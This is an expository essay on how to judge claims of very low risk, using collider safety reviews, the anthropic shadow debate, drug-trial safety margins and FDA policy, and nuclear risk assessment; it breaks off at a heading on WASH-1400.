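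Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks one in a thousand arguments of this quality has a serious flaw, and that if this one does, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility that the argument is sound then adds about one in a billion to the reader's estimate, and the possibility that it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The reader should therefore put the risk about a thousand times higher than the report does. Refining the report's figure to one in a trillion would hardly change the reader's estimate. To bring that estimate down to about one in a billion, the reader would need to think that fewer than one in a million such arguments are seriously flawed.

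Ord and colleagues collect several kinds of evidence on whether one in a thousand is a fair guess at how often arguments fail. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Studies of hospital drug charts imply dosing errors in 1 to 2 per cent of cases, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors.

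These figures are suggestive at best. Most of the journal errors were slips of rounding or copying, which rarely overturn a conclusion, and a physicist with a year to check her sums has a better chance of catching mistakes than a nurse on a night shift. Only the product of P(not A) and P(X|not A) matters. Counting every slip as a flaw raises P(not A), but it should also lower P(X|not A), because most arguments flawed in that sense still reach the right answer.

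The cases in which the theory or model was wrong are more telling. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it from within. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left the reactions of lithium-7 out of their model. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and killed one of the boat's crew.

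Doubt about an argument can in general lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it, but when the claimed figure is one in a billion there is almost no room below it. The reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. The reasoning also applies to itself. If there is a 90 per cent chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and the report's one in a billion is right, the weighted average of the two answers is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

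The weak point is P(X|not A). A conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is bad, so P(X|not A) is the probability one would assign to the disaster if nobody had written the report. It may be tiny for an activity similar to one that people have done safely for centuries. For something new, there is little to base it on, and two careful people's estimates can differ by a factor of a million. The formula doesn't resolve that disagreement, but it shows that a smaller P(X|A) wouldn't resolve it either.

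A separate argument for the same conclusion helps. If two arguments each fail one time in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both fail only one time in a million. But the programmers in the last section worked separately, and their versions still failed on the same inputs. Physicists who learned from the same textbooks may also share a mistake.

### Igniting the atmosphere

During the Second World War, physicists at Los Alamos worried that an atomic bomb might set off a chain reaction in the air or the oceans. Three of them wrote up the analysis in 1946, after the first bombs exploded. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that no self-propagating chain "is likely to be started", however hot the air becomes, because the air loses more energy as radiation than the reactions supply.

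For a nuclear fire to spread, each newly heated region of air has to produce more energy than it loses. The physicists listed the reactions most likely to release energy, chiefly between nitrogen nuclei, and compared the gains with the losses. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed a rate they considered extravagantly high, and the losses still exceeded the gains.

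Deliberate exaggeration protects against a wrong number for a listed reaction, but less against a process nobody listed, which is how Castle Bravo went wrong eight years later. The physicists acknowledged this gap. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds their case convincing but notes that they allowed for a "distant probability" of some more complicated form of burning. They also called for further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

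They gave no probability. Yet Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. Kent asked Hans Bethe, a central figure in the wartime work, where the number came from. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. So Compton set the acceptance criterion himself, and the estimate that met it was apparently not based on any calculation.

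### An argument that needs no list

Sixty years later, some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, might create something that would destroy the Earth. CERN's management commissioned a review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), which concluded that there was no danger. Four of its five authors worked in CERN's own theory division.

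Their main argument is based on cosmic rays, which are high-speed particles from space. The LHC was designed to smash together protons with an energy of 7 trillion electronvolts each. A cosmic ray must have an energy of 10^17 electronvolts to produce an equally energetic collision with a stationary proton, and about 5 × 10^−14 cosmic rays at or above that energy strike each square centimetre of the Earth every second. Over the Earth's whole surface and its 4.5 billion years, that comes to more than 3 × 10^22 collisions. About 10^17 would take place in each of the LHC's two main detectors during its working life. Cosmic rays have therefore already carried out the equivalent of the LHC's whole programme on the Earth about 100,000 times. The Sun, which has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, has undergone the equivalent of about a billion programmes, and all the stars in the visible universe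 together have undergone about 10^31.

This argument does not require a complete list of possible dangers. If collisions at this energy could produce something capable of destroying a planet or a star, natural collisions would already have done so, whether the object is a black hole, a magnetic particle or something no physicist has imagined. Anyone can therefore check whether the stars have survived, instead of trying to rule out every possible mechanism.

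The rule of three gives a rough upper bound on the risk, based on each body's survival. The bounds below assume that a cosmic-ray collision is as dangerous as one in the LHC. The last column multiplies each bound by a world population of 6.5 billion.

| What has survived | LHC programmes run by nature | Upper bound on the chance of disaster per programme | Expected deaths if the risk were at the bound |
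|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth | 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | About 200,000 |
| The Sun | 1 billion | 3 in a billion | About 20 |
| The stars of the visible universe | 10^31 | 3 in 10^31 | Practically none |

The Earth's survival alone would be poor reassurance. Nearly all of the argument's strength comes from the stars.

But LHC and cosmic-ray collisions differ in how fast their products move. In the LHC, the particles meet head-on, so a heavy new object could be left moving slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. A cosmic ray strikes a target at rest, so whatever it produces keeps moving forward and might pass through the planet before doing any harm.

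Ellis and colleagues close this gap case by case. Speed doesn't matter for a bubble of "true vacuum", a hypothetical lower-energy state of space that would expand and destroy everything in its path. Electrically charged black holes would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun. Neutral ones might have escaped, so the review turns to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. Black holes that could destroy the Earth quickly would have destroyed such stars long before they reached the ages astronomers observe. Each step relies on a model of one hazard, so to this extent the argument again depends on a list of hazards people have thought of. The review describes its method as applicable to other exotic phenomena, a claim that is safest to accept for phenomena whose effects don't depend on speed.

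The white-dwarf step came from a paper by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who also co-wrote the review. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of attempts to stop the collider, notes that an earlier safety review, in 2003, relied on the theory that tiny black holes evaporate. The 2008 review instead relied almost entirely on evidence from cosmic rays, and its conclusion went considerably further than that of the paper it drew on. A CERN committee then called the result "proof".

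Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for layering their arguments. If black holes don't evaporate, they should still keep an electric charge that makes them stop in ordinary matter, and if they somehow lose the charge, the argument from white dwarfs still applies. But Ord and colleagues don't think the safety report should have settled the question. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the chance of a serious flaw in the safety case is one in 10,000. The chance of disaster, given a flaw, would then have to be below about 0.15 per cent, and they see no substantive argument for a figure that low.

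*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10^−40. Even if there were only a one in 10,000 chance that the argument was flawed, and only a one in a billion chance of disaster if it was, the risk would be 10^−13, far above his figure. The collider has run without harm since late 2009, but that can't settle the matter either, because the Earth would almost certainly have survived whether the risk was one in a million or one in 10^40.

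### How the physicists set their bounds

Kent's main target was an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in the United States. The fear was that it might produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more strangelets. Two groups of physicists judged the machine safe in 1999. Both had theoretical reasons to think dangerous strangelets impossible. They also derived upper bounds on the risk, one group from the survival of the Moon and the other from the rate at which stars explode.

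The second group's main bound on the risk was 2 in 100 million over the machine's ten-year life, which they called "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied it by a population of 6 billion and got 120 expected deaths. He doubted that anyone would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The leader of a CERN panel called the multiplication "absurd". The first group gave a range of bounds, and said that even one of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

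Kent later suggested how they might have come to write that. If a disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, cosmic rays should have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, which would have had almost no chance of surviving. If the chance of a disaster were one in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made only one dangerous strangelet there on average, and the Moon would have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster at RHIC but is only weak evidence against a one in 10,000 chance of one.

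After Kent's criticism, the first group tightened their calculation and withdrew the reassuring language, saying they would not try to decide what level of risk was acceptable. By then, as Kent understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments based partly on the original version. He knew of no effort to seek authorisation again.

Kent stresses that a bound is not an estimate, and the true risk may well have been zero. He objected that nobody had decided beforehand what risk would be acceptable, so the physicists judged whatever bound they could get to be good enough. He suggested a criterion based on the British limit for nuclear waste, which allows roughly a one in a million yearly chance of killing about five people. Scaled up to the world's population, that gives a limit of about 10^−15 a year, before counting future generations. Kent partly accepts the objection that this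 ignores the benefits of physics. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed comparing the risk with the natural danger from asteroids, which is about one in a billion a year. Kent rejects this comparison because an industry that killed 10,000 people a year couldn't excuse itself by pointing out that everyone dies eventually.

He wanted society to agree on limits in advance and to involve experts with no stake in the experiment. His companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, explains why physicists' ordinary habits are a poor guide to safety. Physicists usually drop an idea that has a 1 per cent chance of being right, and this rarely does harm, but when the planet is at stake, even a one in a million chance of error is alarmingly high. He proposed that a second team should try to refute the safety case, and Ord and colleagues recommend much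 the same.

### The anthropic shadow

Some failures would leave nobody to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes a record of survival unreliable evidence of safety, because people can only look back on a past they survived.

In their simplest example, a supervolcano has a 50 per cent chance of erupting in some period, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving an eruption. There is no eruption in 50 per cent of histories, an eruption with survivors in 5 per cent, and an eruption without survivors in 45 per cent. Only one in 11 of the histories with survivors includes an eruption, so the true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times the frequency in survivors' records. This factor grows without limit as the chance of surviving an eruption falls towards zero, and they conclude that history can give "no confidence" about events that would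 certainly kill everyone. They therefore reject any argument for collider safety based on the age of the Earth or the solar system, including the one in the 2008 review.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that they left out half of the evidence. Survivors do see fewer eruptions than the real rate would suggest, but their survival is itself evidence that the rate is low, and he shows that the two effects cancel.

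Suppose people have survived 11 periods and find traces of one eruption. The chance of an eruption in each period is either 1 in 2, as in the example, or 1 in 11, the frequency in the record.

| Chance of an eruption per period | Chance that people survive all 11 periods | Chance of exactly one eruption, given survival | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.14% | 39% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 11 | 39% | 10% | 3.9% |

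If we take survival for granted and compare only the third column, the evidence favours the higher rate by about four to one. This effect is called the anthropic shadow. But survival is about 280 times as likely at the lower rate, one in 11. If we count both facts, the record favours the lower rate by about 72 to one, which agrees with a simple reading of the history.

The disagreement is over whether one's own existence counts as evidence. Thomas thinks we can learn from our survival even though we couldn't have found ourselves extinct. He asks us to imagine a Martian who watches the Earth from safety and would have seen any extinction. She can learn from the Earth's survival that eruptions are rare. An Earthling who knows the same history has the same evidence, except that he also knows he is the Earthling, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change his estimate. Thomas admits that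 this argument relies on a contested view of how to reason about one's own place in the world. Some rival views make the probability of an ordinary coin toss depend on how many people will exist afterwards, which he considers reason enough to avoid them.

For colliders, the dispute matters less than it might seem. If a black hole had consumed a distant white dwarf, we would still be here to notice, so our survival doesn't bias that part of the argument. A vacuum bubble is the harder case because it would leave no witnesses anywhere it reached. In 2005, the physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom addressed this problem using the Earth's age. If such bubbles were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a bubble arrived, but the Earth formed rather late. They inferred that fewer than one bubble occurs per billion years in our region of space. If Thomas is right,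 we can use the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang as a failure-free record, and the rule of three gives fewer than one per 4.6 billion years. The two bounds differ by a factor of about five, and both cover all the natural collisions in that time, which vastly outnumber those in any collider.

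## What drug trials show before and after approval

Drug researchers can compare people who take a drug with similar people who don't, whereas nobody can compare the Earth with a second Earth that has no collider. They randomly assign patients to receive either the drug or a placebo, which looks the same but has no active ingredient. The two groups are then alike on average in everything except the drug. If the drug group has more heart attacks, and the difference is too large to be luck, the drug is causing the extra ones. This method works even when nobody knows how the drug does its damage, as long as the damage is frequent enough and someone counts it.

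When a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug, it certifies that the benefits outweigh the known risks for a stated use. It can therefore approve a cancer drug that makes most patients ill, though the same side effects would rule out a sleeping pill. The known risks include only harms that the trials had enough patients and enough time to reveal.

### What 1,500 patients can miss

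Regulators in Europe, the United States and Japan agreed in the 1990s on how many patients should take a new medicine before approval. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) applies to medicines that people take for more than six months for conditions that aren't life-threatening. It calls for about 1,500 patients in all, of whom 300 to 600 take the drug for six months and 100 for a year. Companies need more patients if animal studies or related drugs raise concerns, or if the benefit is small.

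The table uses the rule of three to show the highest rate at which a harm could still occur if none of these patients suffered it. The last column gives the chance that a harm affecting one patient in 1,000 would not appear.

| Patients who took the drug | Highest rate still believable after no cases | Chance of missing a 1 in 1,000 harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500, for any length of time | 1 in 500 | 22% |
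| 600, for six months | 1 in 200 | 55% |
| 300, for six months | 1 in 100 | 74% |
| 100, for a year | 3 in 100 | 90% |

The European Medicines Agency itself gives the 3 per cent figure, and does not expect trials before approval to characterise harms rarer than one in 1,000. If a million people then take the medicine, a harm at that rate will injure 1,000 of them.

The table also assumes that a single case would arouse suspicion. That may be true of liver failure in a healthy 30-year-old, but not of heart attacks, because many patients would have had one anyway. If a drug raises the rate of heart attacks by half, the extra cases look just like the others, and only a comparison group reveals them. The longer studies often have no such group, as the guideline acknowledges.

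### Rofecoxib

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, caused a harm of this kind. The FDA approved it in 1999. In the VIGOR trial, published the next year, 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or an older painkiller, naproxen, for a median of nine months. Serious stomach and gut complications were half as common with rofecoxib, which was designed to reduce them, as with naproxen. But 0.4 per cent of the patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 per cent of those on naproxen.

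VIGOR had no placebo group, so its result could mean either that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation, although naproxen would have had to prevent about three-quarters of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. The 1995 guideline had already said that a comparison with another active drug can't show how often patients would have the event without either drug.

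Merck then ran APPROVe, a trial in 2,586 patients, to see whether rofecoxib prevented bowel polyps. This time it compared the drug with a placebo. Forty-six patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, a stroke or another event caused by a blood clot, against 26 on placebo, about twice the rate. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, more than five years after its approval.

Rofecoxib caused about seven extra events a year in every 1,000 patients. That is seven times the guideline's threshold of about one in 1,000, below which trials are not expected to characterise a harm. But the 100 patients a company must follow for a year would have an average of 1.5 events instead of 0.8, a difference nobody could have noticed.

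### Finding no harm and ruling harm out

Suppose 1,500 patients take a new drug, 1,500 take a placebo, and 15 in each group have a heart attack. The investigators will report no significant difference. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two risks, meaning the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.5 to 2, so the drug might halve the risk of a heart attack or double it.

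To rule out harm, investigators have to choose a margin in advance, the largest increase in risk they will accept, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the increase in risk lies below it. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. A company with a harmful drug can easily find no significant harm by running a small trial, because small trials produce wide confidence intervals. In a non-inferiority test, a wide interval counts against the company because its upper end will usually lie above the margin.

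The FDA's clearest use of such a margin followed an alarm about rosiglitazone, a widely prescribed type 2 diabetes drug. The FDA had long approved diabetes drugs because they lowered blood sugar, although most people with diabetes die of heart and artery disease. In 2007, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials and estimated that rosiglitazone raised the odds of a heart attack by 43 per cent, with a confidence interval from 3 to 98 per cent. Few of those trials were designed to count heart attacks. Krentz and Hompesch, in *Cardiovascular Safety of New Drugs for Diabetes*, describe the FDA's experience with rosiglitazone as the main reason for the rule that followed.

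The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) sets two margins for the ratio of cardiovascular risk on a new drug to the risk in the comparison group. Before approval, the company should show that the upper end of the ratio's 95 per cent confidence interval is below 1.8. If the upper end is between 1.3 and 1.8, the company can sell the drug but generally has to run another trial to bring it below 1.3. Another trial may not be needed if the upper end is below 1.3 before approval. The FDA added that a best estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end were below 1.8. It asked for patients at high risk, follow-up of perhaps two years or more, and an independent committee to judge each reported heart attack or stroke without knowing which treatment the patient had received.

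The guidance gives no derivation for either number. The FDA was setting a limit on how much doubt could remain about a drug that probably caused no rise in heart attacks and strokes. It was not declaring a 30 per cent rise acceptable, which would be a serious harm in a drug that millions of people take.

The number of events in a trial, rather than the number of patients, determines how much doubt remains. If equal numbers take the drug and the placebo, D of them have an event, and R is the observed ratio, the upper end of the interval is roughly

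R × e^(3.92/√D)

If the events split evenly between the groups, R is 1, and 45 events are enough to bring the upper confidence limit below 1.8, while 224 bring it below 1.3. A harmless drug can still fail by chance, so to have a 90 per cent chance of passing, its maker needs about 122 events for the 1.8 margin and about 611 for the 1.3 margin. With 611 events, a drug that truly raised the risk by 30 per cent would pass the 1.3 margin only one time in 40, and one that raised it by 15 per cent would pass about one time in three.

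### SAVOR-TIMI 53

The FDA approved saxagliptin, a pill that lowers blood sugar, in 2009. Its makers, AstraZeneca and Bristol-Myers Squibb, then paid for a large trial, SAVOR-TIMI 53, to meet the new requirement. According to *Gliptins and Cardiovascular Outcomes*, the investigators planned for 12,000 patients and 1,040 events. Events occurred more slowly than expected, so the investigators recruited several thousand more patients.

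*Saxagliptin and Cardiovascular Outcomes in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (Scirica, Bhatt and colleagues, 2013) reports on 16,492 patients followed for a median of 2.1 years. All had heart or artery disease or several risk factors for it. The main outcome, which was cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke, occurred in 613 patients on saxagliptin and 609 on placebo. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of events in the two groups over time, was 1.00, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.12. The formula above gives the same upper end for these 1,222 events.

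The drug had passed comfortably. In this kind of test, though, patients who stop taking their pills make the two groups more alike, which makes a harmful drug look harmless. Eighteen per cent of the saxagliptin group had stopped early. To check for this problem, the investigators also counted only events during treatment or within 30 days of the last dose. The ratio was then 1.03 and the upper end 1.17, still well below 1.3.

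In the same trial, 289 patients on saxagliptin were hospitalized for heart failure, compared with 228 on placebo. The hazard ratio was 1.27 (confidence interval 1.07 to 1.51), and the difference amounts to about one extra admission for every 140 patients treated over two years. The drug would have failed the FDA's margin if it had applied to heart failure.

The investigators had also chosen in advance a broader combined outcome that included heart failure, but it did not reveal the excess. That outcome occurred in 1,059 patients on saxagliptin and 1,034 on placebo, a ratio of 1.02, partly because fewer patients on saxagliptin had operations to reopen or bypass blocked arteries. Combining outcomes narrows the confidence interval by adding events, but it also allows a fall in one harm to offset a rise in another.

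Scirica and colleagues called the heart failure result unexpected and warned that it might be a false positive, because they had tested many outcomes. The warning was fair, since they list eleven clinical outcomes together. If the drug affected none of them and they were independent, at least one would show a difference this striking about 7 per cent of the time. Several outcomes overlap, so the true figure is probably lower. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* reports that the excess in heart failure subsided 10 to 11 months after treatment began, and that a later analysis of a related drug, alogliptin, found no effect on heart failure. Regulators nevertheless advised caution in giving saxagliptin to people with heart failure, according to *Impact of DPP-4 Inhibitors in Patients with Diabetes Mellitus and Heart Failure*.

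An earlier pooled analysis of the smaller trials before approval found significantly fewer major cardiovascular events in patients on saxagliptin than in the comparison groups. The large trial found no such reduction.

The trial therefore supports only a narrow claim about saxagliptin. When people with diabetes and a high risk of heart disease take it for about two years, it doesn't raise their combined rate of cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke by more than about 12 per cent. At the placebo group's rate, a rise of that size would mean four or five extra events a year in every 1,000 patients. The result doesn't cover ten years of treatment, or patients on dialysis, whom the investigators excluded. It also couldn't cover heart failure, because the margin applied only to the harms that the FDA had named. A randomised trial can reveal a harm that nobody expected, as this one probably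 did, but investigators can set a margin only for a harm they have thought of, so they can't certify that a drug causes no other harm.

### What became of the rule and of rosiglitazone

Similar drugs from other makers also passed. The table's figures come from *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* and *Emerging role of antidiabetic drugs in cardiorenal protection*. The combined outcome in TECOS also included hospital admission for unstable angina, a severe form of chest pain.

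| Trial | Drug | Patients | Hazard ratio | Upper end of interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVOR-TIMI 53 | Saxagliptin | 16,492 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| EXAMINE | Alogliptin | 5,380 | 0.96 | 1.16 |
| TECOS | Sitagliptin | 14,671 | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| CARMELINA | Linagliptin | 6,979 | 1.02 | 1.17 |

In trials of some other diabetes drugs, patients taking the drug had fewer cardiovascular events than patients on placebo. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, notes that the FDA later approved two of these drugs, Jardiance and Victoza, for reducing cardiovascular deaths. The rule that led to these trials was intended to exclude harm, and companies had previously had little reason to look for this benefit.

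In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the rule because none of the trials had found an increase in heart attacks or other events caused by blocked arteries. The draft that replaced it, the FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), has no margin and instead recommends at least 4,000 patient-years of treatment in late-stage trials, with 1,500 patients treated for a year and 500 for two. At least 1,200 patients should be over 65 or have heart or kidney disease. The FDA's advisers had also stressed that companies should keep collecting data on heart problems beyond those caused by blocked arteries, which would include heart failure.

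These numbers are far above those in the 1995 guideline, but they would not be enough to show that a drug meets the old margin. If one patient in 100 has a heart attack or stroke each year, and the comparison group is the same size, 4,000 patient-years on the drug would yield about 80 events across both groups. Even if those events were split equally, the upper end of the confidence interval for the risk ratio would be about 1.55. The FDA now relies partly on the good record of earlier diabetes drugs, which is a poor guide to the safety of a drug that works in a new way.

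The concern that led to the rule has also weakened. In 2010 the FDA restricted rosiglitazone to patients whose diabetes other drugs could not control, and European regulators suspended its sale. In 2013 the FDA decided to lift the restrictions after independent researchers at Duke University re-examined RECORD, a trial in 4,447 patients, and confirmed that it showed no increase in heart attacks or deaths compared with standard drugs. The agency ended the last special safety measures in 2015. But RECORD had too few heart attacks to establish whether rosiglitazone raises the risk of having one. In the original results, the confidence interval for the heart attack hazard ratio ran from 0.80 to 1.63, so the trial did not show an increase but could not rule out one of 30 per cent. It did confirm that rosiglitazone roughly doubles the rate of heart failure.

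### Harms that appear after approval

Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reports that 32 per cent of them had at least one safety action after approval, over a median of 11.7 years. There were 123 actions: 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American label), 59 safety announcements and three withdrawals. Fricker reports that the median time from approval to the first action was 4.2 years.

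The FDA certified that the benefits outweighed the risks then known, and it did not reverse that judgement on safety grounds for 219 of the 222 drugs. Calling these figures a failure rate of one in three would therefore be too harsh. But the list of known risks was incomplete for about a third of the drugs, and it usually took years to find out. The count could be too low, since it includes only harms that someone detected.

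*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) examined 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2020 on early evidence, such as tumour shrinkage. Thirty-six (69 per cent) later had a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions added ordinary warnings to the label, which Downing and colleagues did not count. Without them, at most 12 drugs (23 per cent) had an action, although the follow-up was shorter than in Downing and colleagues' study. In *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents*, 14 of the 37 targeted cancer drugs gained at least one new boxed warning after approval.

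Such counts depend on how hard people look. The FDA required the makers of 13 of the 52 cancer drugs to examine safety in the studies they ran to confirm a benefit. Of those 13 drugs, 12 later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. Mooghali and colleagues suggest that active monitoring may make harms easier to find. Another possible explanation is that the FDA required safety studies for the drugs it was already worried about. If the first explanation is right, the other 39 drugs look safer partly because their harms were less likely to be detected.

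Doctors, patients and companies send the FDA reports of suspected side effects, which the agency has published daily instead of quarterly since August 2025. These reports are good for detecting rare and striking injuries, but they can't rule out a harm because nobody knows how many cases went unreported or how many patients would have fallen ill without the drug. A doctor whose 70-year-old arthritis patient had a heart attack while taking rofecoxib had no particular reason to report it, since heart attacks are common at that age.

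The FDA can also order companies to run further studies. Of the 110 new drugs it approved from 2009 to 2012, 97 came with at least one such requirement, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. SAVOR-TIMI 53 was one such study, and by the time it ended, doctors had been prescribing saxagliptin for about four years.

### The FDA's changes of 2025 and 2026

For decades the FDA generally wanted two convincing trials before it approved a drug. In February 2026 its commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and gene therapies, announced that one trial with supporting evidence would be the default. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, accept that a second trial reduces false positives. A drug that does nothing has a 250 in 10,000 chance of being favoured by one trial and about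 a 6 in 10,000 chance of being favoured by two. They argue that this reduction matters less now that researchers usually know how a drug works before they test it. They also point out that many drugs the FDA approved on two trials later proved unsafe or useless, and that a second badly designed trial adds little.

Their argument depends on how many of the drugs that reach a trial work. Suppose half of them do, and a trial detects a working drug 90 per cent of the time. After one successful trial, about 3 per cent of the approved drugs would be useless. If only one in ten works, 20 per cent of the approved drugs would be useless after one successful trial and less than 1 per cent after two. Prasad and Makary say that the FDA may still demand a second trial when a drug's mechanism is unclear or when the trial measures only a short-term or indirect effect. In those cases there is least reason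 beforehand to think the drug works.

The FDA's decision to drop its two-study requirement changes little for many drugs. Kaplan (2026) found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that, since 2017, new drugs have most often been approved with one supporting study. According to the consultancy AgencyIQ, cited in BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, 66 per cent of new drugs in 2024 relied on a single trial. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre for more than 20 years, said the policy made sense and would mainly affect drugs for common diseases, according to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026).

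Drugs for common diseases would also injure the most people if a harm went undetected. A second trial tests the benefit again and adds patients in whom a harm can appear. If two equal trials used to supply all of the guideline's 1,500 patients, and a company now ran only one, the highest rate of harm compatible with seeing no cases would rise from one in 500 to one in 250. Companies could avoid this by making the remaining trial larger. Prasad and Makary wrote that the change would accompany a new effort to collect data on all drugs and devices after approval, but they gave no details.

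Under a pilot programme that began in 2025, the FDA also aims to decide on selected drugs in one to two months instead of six to eight. The physician Aaron Kesselheim, quoted in The Scientist's *New FDA Policies for Faster Drug Reviews Met with Mixed Reactions*, doubts that this leaves reviewers enough time to analyse a company's data from scratch, as they normally do. Downing and colleagues had found that safety actions after approval were more common among drugs the FDA approved close to its deadline, which is consistent with his concern but doesn't prove that haste was the cause.

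Both Makary and Prasad have since left their posts, and the evidence the FDA asks for has changed again in at least one case. They had insisted that uniQure run a new trial of its gene therapy for Huntington's disease, with sham surgery for the comparison group. Under Prasad's successor, the agency decided that the existing data, which compared treated patients with patients outside the trial, were enough for a review, according to BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis on board with regulatory framework tailored to rare disease therapies*. Whichever decision was better, an acceptance criterion that depends on who holds the office was not fixed in advance.

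The FDA went further for the rarest diseases in November 2025, when it introduced a "plausible mechanism" route for treatments needed by too few patients for a randomised trial. A year later it published draft guidance on gene-editing treatments for individual patients, which also covers their management after approval, according to Legal 500's *FDA Signals A “Fit-for-Purpose” Era For Rare Disease Developers* (2026). A treatment made for one person can't have its own randomised comparison group, so doctors will have to learn about its long-term safety largely by monitoring patients after treatment.

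## Calculated reactor risk against the operating record

Nuclear regulators estimate a reactor's risk with a calculation called probabilistic risk assessment, because they can't wait for its core to melt to learn the risk. Engineers measure how often pumps, valves and generators fail, which happens often enough to count. From those rates they work out how often several would fail together and let the core overheat.

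The calculated risk of a reactor accident can be extremely low. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, collected figures for three reactor models that India was buying or considering. Areva put the chance of core damage in its EPR at about one in 1.4 million a year, and Westinghouse put the chance for its AP1000 at one in 2 million. The Indian operator of the Russian reactors at Kudankulam put theirs at one in 10 million. The world's power reactors have now run for more than 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), so we can compare such calculations with the operating record.

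### How the calculation works

The analyst starts with an initiating event, something that disturbs normal operation, and traces what would have to go wrong next. Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity supply once every ten years. It then needs one of two diesel generators to run the cooling pumps, and each generator fails to start one time in 100. The possible outcomes form an event tree:

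| First generator | Second generator | Calculation | Times per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | Not needed | 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.099 | Core stays cool |
| Fails | Starts | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.00099 | Core stays cool |
| Fails | Fails | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.00001 | Core damage |

A calculation for a single initiating event might put core damage at once in 100,000 years. A real assessment covers many initiating events, and the analyst adds up the frequencies of all the accident sequences that end in core damage. The analyst can then estimate how likely the containment building is to hold, how much radioactivity would escape and how many people it would harm.

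Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 assumes that the generators fail independently. If one failure in ten instead has a cause that stops both, such as dirty fuel from a shared tank, the chance that both fail is about 0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009), or 0.00108. That is about eleven times higher, and core damage would then occur about once in 9,300 years. A third generator on the same tank would hardly help, because the dirty fuel would stop it too.

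Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators. Raju calculates that if each had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, and they failed independently, 12 would fail together about once in 100 billion years. The tsunami of March 2011 disabled 12 at once. Analysts allow for shared causes they have identified, but they have to estimate how often each one occurs, and joint failures are too rare to give them much data.

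### WASH-1400 and Three Mile Island

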